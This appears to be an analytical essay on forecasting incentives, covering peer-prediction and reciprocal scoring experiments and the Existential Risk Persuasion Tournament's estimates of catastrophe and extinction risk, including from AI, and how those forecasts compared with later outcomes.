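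Karger and colleagues compare the ranking with later research. Sharma and colleagues found that limits on large gatherings did little in Europe, and the forecasters had ranked a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people second from last. But several studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked highest of the single policies. Karger and colleagues suggest that the order in their study was stricter than most real ones. That may be true, but such differences in definition should then also weaken the evidence from results that matched the ranking.

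The forecasts of total deaths can be checked better, because the actual totals became known. The median forecast for 2020 was about 280,000, and the country reported just under 379,000. For 2021 the median forecast was about 110,000, and the typical forecaster gave only a 5% chance to more than 300,000 deaths. The country had reported almost 317,000 by 29 September. Karger and colleagues note that the 2020 forecast was in line with other projections at the time, as one would expect if everyone relied on similar models.

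These errors affect the estimates of lives saved, but they do not show that the ranking was wrong. The forecasters expected the top bundle to prevent about 17% of deaths in 2020. If that percentage was right, the bundle would have saved about 64,000 people rather than 48,000.

In the survey that followed this tournament, seven of the 19 forecasters who answered admitted to sometimes departing from their exact beliefs. All seven gave as one reason that their own team's median was a good guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate. Four had suspected the other team of bias, and three thought they might have information that the other team lacked. The platform showed forecasters their own team's median as they worked, which made it easy to drift towards that figure.

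The seven estimated that their reports differed from their beliefs by 15% on average, which Karger and colleagues call minimal. But 15% of 280,000 deaths is 42,000, more than the estimated effect of any single policy. If a forecaster shifted the forecasts with and without a policy by the same amount, the shift would cancel out when Karger and colleagues subtracted one from the other. The survey did not establish whether forecasters did this.

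### Other experiments that pay people for agreeing

People can quickly learn to exploit payments for agreement. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) describes an online game in which each player secretly received one of two kinds of candy from a house of unknown type, then reported which kind they had. Their pay depended on how their report compared with other players' reports. Under one payment rule, honest players could expect 91 cents a round, but if everyone always named the same candy, they would each get $1.20 or $1.50. Players could not talk to each other, but they could see earlier reports. Where coordinated answers paid best, most players ended up coordinating. When Gao and colleagues changed the rules so that coordinating paid less than honesty, players stopped coordinating but did not become honest. Without any payment for agreement, most players consistently told the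 truth.

This is a warning, but the game was unusually easy to exploit. Players had 20 or 30 rounds to learn from each other, and telling the truth took no effort, so an incentive could not improve their answers by encouraging more work. People forecasting extinction don't see results from repeated rounds that would help them coordinate, and an honest answer may take them days of research.

A few honest people may not be enough to prevent coordination. In *Truth by Consensus*, Camera, Garratt and Monnet (2024) found experimentally that people routinely misreported an event everyone knew about when they could gain money by doing so. They also proved that consensus cannot guarantee the truth even if some participants have to be honest. This counts against relying on a single diligent forecaster like Anna, though most forecasters have less to gain from a particular wrong answer than these participants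 had.

The experiment in *The Effectiveness of Peer Prediction in Long-Term Forecasting* (Mandal, Radanović and Parkes, 2020) was closer to real forecasting. For one week in October 2018, 891 online workers forecast 18 events in sport, politics, business and entertainment. Some earned money for accuracy, some received daily payments based on other workers' forecasts, and some received a mixture of the two. The daily payments rose with agreement between forecasts on the same question and fell with agreement between forecasts on different questions, so workers could not profit by giving the same answer to everything.

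Workers who were paid daily updated their forecasts more often but were no more accurate. On a scale where 1 is perfect, average scores ranged from 0.717 to 0.726 across the four payment schemes, below the 0.75 that someone would have scored by answering 50% to every question. The average of the workers' forecasts scored about 0.80, so as a crowd they knew something, and Lehmann's conclusion that they had no foresight is a little harsh. But we can't learn much about incentives from people who know this little, and a week is too short to test long-term forecasting. No group received a flat fee, so the experiment also can't show whether paying for agreement is better than just asking.

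The evidence on small probabilities is more encouraging. Lehmann reports that when Atanasov and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of rewarding forecasts of unlikely events, proxy scoring made forecasts significantly more accurate than offering no reward, and did about as well as the Brier score. This is relevant to extinction, where probabilities are also small, but it is again evidence for proxy scoring, not for having two groups predict each other.

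Baillon, Peker and van der Zee ran an experiment, also described by Lehmann, on how the way people are paid affects their effort. Participants had to work out which of two boxes of marbles was the right one, and could do extra unpaid tasks to see more marbles from it. Those who could win money by betting on the truth did the most extra tasks, those who bet on other people's answers did fewer, and those on a flat fee did the fewest. The experimenters explained the payments in full and gave no hint that honesty was the best policy, so such a hint cannot explain the result.

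### Finding good forecasters

Comparing forecasters with each other may also help organisers identify the skilled ones. Scores based on events depend partly on luck. If an event with a 10% chance happens, a forecaster who correctly said 10% gets a Brier score of 0.81, while one who said 50% gets 0.25 (lower is better). Telling the Future, a newsletter by a participant in the Good Judgment Project, estimates that it takes about 100 questions to separate skilled forecasters from lucky ones. *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* presents comparing forecasters with a group's combined forecast as a way to avoid this noise. A good crowd would also have said about 10%, so the forecaster who said 10% gets credit straight away.

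Lehmann, Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock (2023) scored forecasters in past tournaments against the outcomes of questions that had resolved and against the crowd's forecasts on those that had not. The combined score predicted final accuracy better than past results alone, especially early on, when few questions had resolved. But the comparison with the crowd predicted accuracy extremely well in one of their two datasets and barely at all in the other.

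The forecasters in such tournaments were trying to predict events. Lehmann points out that they might have answered differently if they had been paid to match each other, so these results cannot show that reciprocal scoring keeps people honest. A measure that identifies good forecasters when nobody is trying to score well on it may stop working once people are rewarded for their scores.

Organisers who need a good reference panel can also test candidates directly. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a one-hour test, with tasks such as revising a probability given new evidence, that explains 75% of the variation in how accurately people forecast a wide range of events. *Telling the Future* notes that an earlier version was better at identifying the worst forecasters than the best. Screening out the worst would still help reciprocal scoring, because the panel's median is reliable as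 long as most members are competent.

In a study described in *Metapredictions as Tools for Identifying Talented Forecasters* (2024), participants first gave their own forecast, then predicted what an average forecaster and a superforecaster would say. They could then revise their own forecast. Asking people for their own forecast as well as these predictions shows when they expect good forecasters to disagree with them, which a single forecast under reciprocal scoring would hide.

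## Use in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) asked people both what they believed about human extinction and what they expected others to say. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Karger is research director, ran it from June to October 2022.

The pairing came from the 2022 proposal by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, who call it shadowing. Whenever organisers ask a question that will not resolve for years, they also ask each forecaster to predict the other team's median answer, which they can score within hours or days. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock call these scores a silver standard and accuracy about events the gold standard. They would trust the silver scores only where using them reduces noise or bias in the estimates, or helps predict things that can be checked.

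Shadowing lets a forecaster who expects others to disagree with her write down both her own probability and theirs, so she has no reason to shade her own. But if the question concerns 2100, nobody can pay her for the accuracy of her own probability. The XPT's extinction estimates are therefore stated beliefs, not forecasts made under reciprocal scoring as the 2021 paper defined it. Intersubjective accuracy, or how well a person predicts other people's forecasts, served as a possible guide to whose beliefs deserve weight.

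### Stages, payments and results

The tournament began with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, biological risks and nuclear war. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone, then joined online groups of only superforecasters or only experts. In the last two stages, they worked in mixed teams and read another team's arguments. The tournament had 59 questions. The Institute later counted 172, probably because many questions covered several dates.

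The organisers offered participants between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy, for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks. They also promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, payable after those dates. On some questions, they rewarded participants for predicting their peers' forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes bonuses for people who both wrote persuasive explanations and predicted other participants' forecasts accurately. Someone who persuades her teammates also changes the forecasts she is trying to predict, but few people changed their minds, so this probably mattered little.

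These were the median forecasts for 2100. A catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of the world's population within five years.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |

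Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* quotes the AI figures from The Economist. In percentage points, experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. The ratios were much more similar, with experts giving about eight times the superforecasters' probability for AI extinction and about seven times for nuclear extinction.

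Four months of argument hardly moved either side. The Institute wrote in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that it had expected deliberation to bring the forecasts together. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find the result puzzling if participants were sifting the evidence methodically, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views when embarrassing feedback becomes less likely.

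The gap between experts and superforecasters survived four months of debate, so under reciprocal scoring the choice of reference panel would largely decide the answer. Suppose the Institute had asked only for predictions of the superforecasters' median on AI extinction. An expert who believed 3% but expected that median to be 0.38% would have done best to report 0.38%. If the experts had been the panel, a superforecaster who knew their views would have reported 3%. In both cases the organisers would have seen a consensus that didn't exist. However, if the penalty were the squared distance from the panel's median, the incentive to conform would be tiny, because the expert who reported 3% anyway would lose only about seven cents of a $100 prize.

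### Why the best predictors of others saw less risk

Forecasters who were better at predicting other participants' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. One explanation is that they were better judges of risk. Knowing the arguments on both sides and noticing where one's own opinion is unusual help in predicting what a group of careful people will say, and should also help in judging the risk itself.

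Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock say that skill at predicting forecasters and skill at predicting events are closely related in the short run. They cite the 2021 experiments by Karger and colleagues, in which people paid for matching superforecasters' forecasts were about as accurate as people paid for predicting the events themselves. But superforecasters' answers to short-run questions are usually close to the truth, so forecasts that match theirs will usually be accurate too. Nobody knows whether the panel's forecasts of extinction are close to the truth.

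The other explanation is that people near the majority view find the majority easier to predict. Most of us assume that others think somewhat as we do. Suppose the true median is 1%, and everyone's guess of it lies 30% of the way from the median towards their own belief:

guess = 0.7 × median + 0.3 × own belief

Someone who believes 0.01% will guess that others believe 0.70% and miss by 0.3 percentage points. Someone who believes 20% will guess 6.7% and miss by 5.7 points. The second person looks far worse at predicting others, although both project their own views to the same degree. People with low estimates can't guess too low by much, because no probability can fall below zero.

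The result depends on how the organiser measures the distance. If people project on a logarithmic scale instead, the person at 0.01% guesses about 0.25%, which is too low by a factor of four, and the person at 20% guesses about 2.5%, which is too high by a factor of 2.5. The person with the low estimate is now the worse predictor if errors are measured as ratios. A finding that held on both scales would be much harder to explain by projection.

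The make-up of the tournament also favoured people with low estimates. Superforecasters were 53% of those who started, but only about 19% of them dropped out, compared with 51% of the experts, so they were roughly 65% of those who remained at the end. Many had spent years in tournaments with other superforecasters and could use that experience to predict the group's forecasts.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues add that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of that risk. People who project their own views onto others would make this error. The same proponents made extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the short run, and Karger and colleagues take both patterns as signs of a search for confirming evidence. The second pattern can also arise without such a search, because someone who thinks that AI will become dangerous only in the 2040s should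 give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100.

Organisers could separate better judgement from projection by asking everyone to predict both groups' medians and scoring the answers separately. If people with low estimates understand other forecasters better, they should predict the worried experts at least as well as those experts predict each other. If projection explains the finding, each side should be best at predicting its own members.

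They could also compare forecasters who hold the same view, such as those who all put extinction from AI at about 1%, so that nobody has the advantage of being nearer the majority. If those who predict others best are also the most accurate on questions that have resolved, intersubjective accuracy measures something useful. The best evidence would come from questions the majority got wrong, since a forecaster who predicted the majority's mistake without sharing it can't have simply assumed that others agreed with them.

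### The questions that have resolved

By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts performed equally well overall. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, according to the summary in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

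Short-run accuracy had no significant correlation with estimates of long-run risk, and all the correlations were close to zero. This is weak evidence against the idea that low estimates come from better judgement, because better judges should presumably also have done better on the questions that resolved. The evidence is weak because there were only 38 questions, far fewer than the hundred or so needed, according to Telling the Future, to tell skilled forecasters from lucky ones. Many of the 38 were also about unlikely events that did not happen, or about things that change slowly. Individual forecasters did not beat a rule that assumed no change, or one that extended the current trend.

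The Institute's summary compares short-run accuracy with risk estimates but not with intersubjective accuracy. The second comparison is needed under the 2022 proposal, which based trust in silver-standard scores on how well they predict checkable outcomes.

The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's forecasts, which supports using a panel's median as the stand-in for truth. But there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and it did not beat trend extrapolation.

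Equal performance overall hid large differences by subject. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and the experts more so. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. On AI both groups were too cautious, and the superforecasters more so. These are the probabilities they had given to what happened:

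| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four events depended on how fast language models improved, so the superforecasters made something closer to one large mistake than four. Multiplying the probabilities would give odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' forecasts, but that calculation assumes the events were independent.

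Forecasters had made a similar mistake before. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Jacob Steinhardt, who tracked forecasts of AI benchmarks between 2021 and 2023. Superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress by the widest margins, while forecasts by Steinhardt and by the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus were the best calibrated.

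### Superforecasters as the reference panel on AI

Ordinary scoring rewards someone who sees that the superforecasters are wrong. Reciprocal scoring with a panel of superforecasters charges her for it. Imagine someone who in 2022 gave a 60% chance to the Olympiad gold by July 2025, and who rightly guessed that superforecasters would say 2.3%. With a prize of $100 × (1 − squared distance), this is what she would have received:

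| Her report | Scored against the event | Scored against superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | $84 | $67 |
| 2.3% | $5 | $100 |

Superforecasters underestimated AI progress both in Steinhardt's experiment and in the XPT, and anyone who has followed those results can expect them to do so again, at least until they adjust. A participant who knows this record and wants the prize would forecast somewhat less AI progress than she actually expects. The panel's mistakes would matter less if they were unpredictable, because nobody could profit by copying them in advance.

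Forecasters can underestimate benchmark scores without underestimating the risk of extinction, and a follow-up project by the Forecasting Research Institute helps to show how the two are connected. The project included 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, who were mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Karger described the results in Rodriguez and Harris's *#200* (2024), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group an 88% chance, that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The sceptics also gave a 30% chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, compared with 40% for the concerned group.

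Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing. Superforecasters have already been wrong about timing, as they expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. This makes a superforecaster panel's estimate for 2100 more likely to be too low than too high, but we can't tell by how much. Dangerous consequences might follow high benchmark scores quickly or only after decades, and the participants didn't expect near-term results to settle the disagreement. They expected the most informative question resolving by 2030 to narrow the initial gap of about 25 percentage points by about one point.

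Replacing superforecasters with AI experts would replace one doubtful panel with another. About 42% of the XPT's experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which many people work on extinction risk, compared with 9% of superforecasters. A mixed panel seems better, but when its members' forecasts cluster around two very different values, the median depends heavily on which group is larger. At the XPT's dropout rates, a panel that began with almost equal numbers of each would have ended with nearly twice as many superforecasters as experts. An organiser could instead choose members by their record on AI questions, and report the two groups' medians separately whenever they disagree this much.

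### Participants, reviewers and very small numbers

Some participants doubt that the debate was good enough to change anyone's mind. In the comments below the Institute's announcement, one recalls spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time the details were hard to remember. The dozen team members were mostly anonymous, and the others' notes seemed hastily written. Another participant thought comment threads were unsuited to such complicated subjects and had wanted to set up calls. One commenter suspected that the experts who agreed to join, and then stayed, were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, which would make them a poor guide to what experts in general believe.

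Karger answers the complaint about engagement by pointing to the follow-up project, whose participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. He thinks they largely understood each other's arguments by the end, yet they converged very little. This is a fair answer to the claim that more discussion would have produced agreement, but it doesn't address the worry about intersubjective accuracy. XPT participants who barely read each other's notes would have had to guess what the others thought, and projection does the most harm when people are guessing.

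The Unjournal, which publishes reviews of research outside the journal system, released two reviews of the tournament report in 2024, beginning with *Evaluation 1 of “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. It later used an AI model to compare the journal version with the reviewers' suggestions, and reported that the journal version did not adopt several major ones, including a request for more statistical inference. Readers can easily misunderstand the report's 95% intervals around the medians. As commenters on the announcement pointed out, these intervals describe uncertainty about what the median member of each group would say. They do not describe how unsure the forecasters were or how far the whole group might be from the truth.

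Karger's main caveat is that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", so the estimates could be too high or too low. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, people's estimates of extinction risk were six orders of magnitude lower when they stated them as odds, such as one in a million, instead of as percentages. An employee of the Institute, writing in a personal capacity, thought the format had probably affected tournament participants less than the public, because most of the experts had already formed views and superforecasters should be more fluent with probabilities. The commenter who had raised the issue agreed, but replied that even an effect much smaller than six orders of magnitude could be enormous. If asking for odds lowered the superforecasters' estimate of AI extinction by only three orders of magnitude, it would fall from 0.38% to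 about 1 in 260,000.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had recommended training people to work with probabilities below 1%. Paying those people to predict each other's forecasts would not show whether the training had worked. If a percentage scale inflates everyone's answers, it also inflates the reference panel's median, and the forecasters who give the inflated figure earn the most. An organiser could detect this effect by randomly assigning half of a group of similar forecasters to answer in percentages and half in odds, then comparing the medians.
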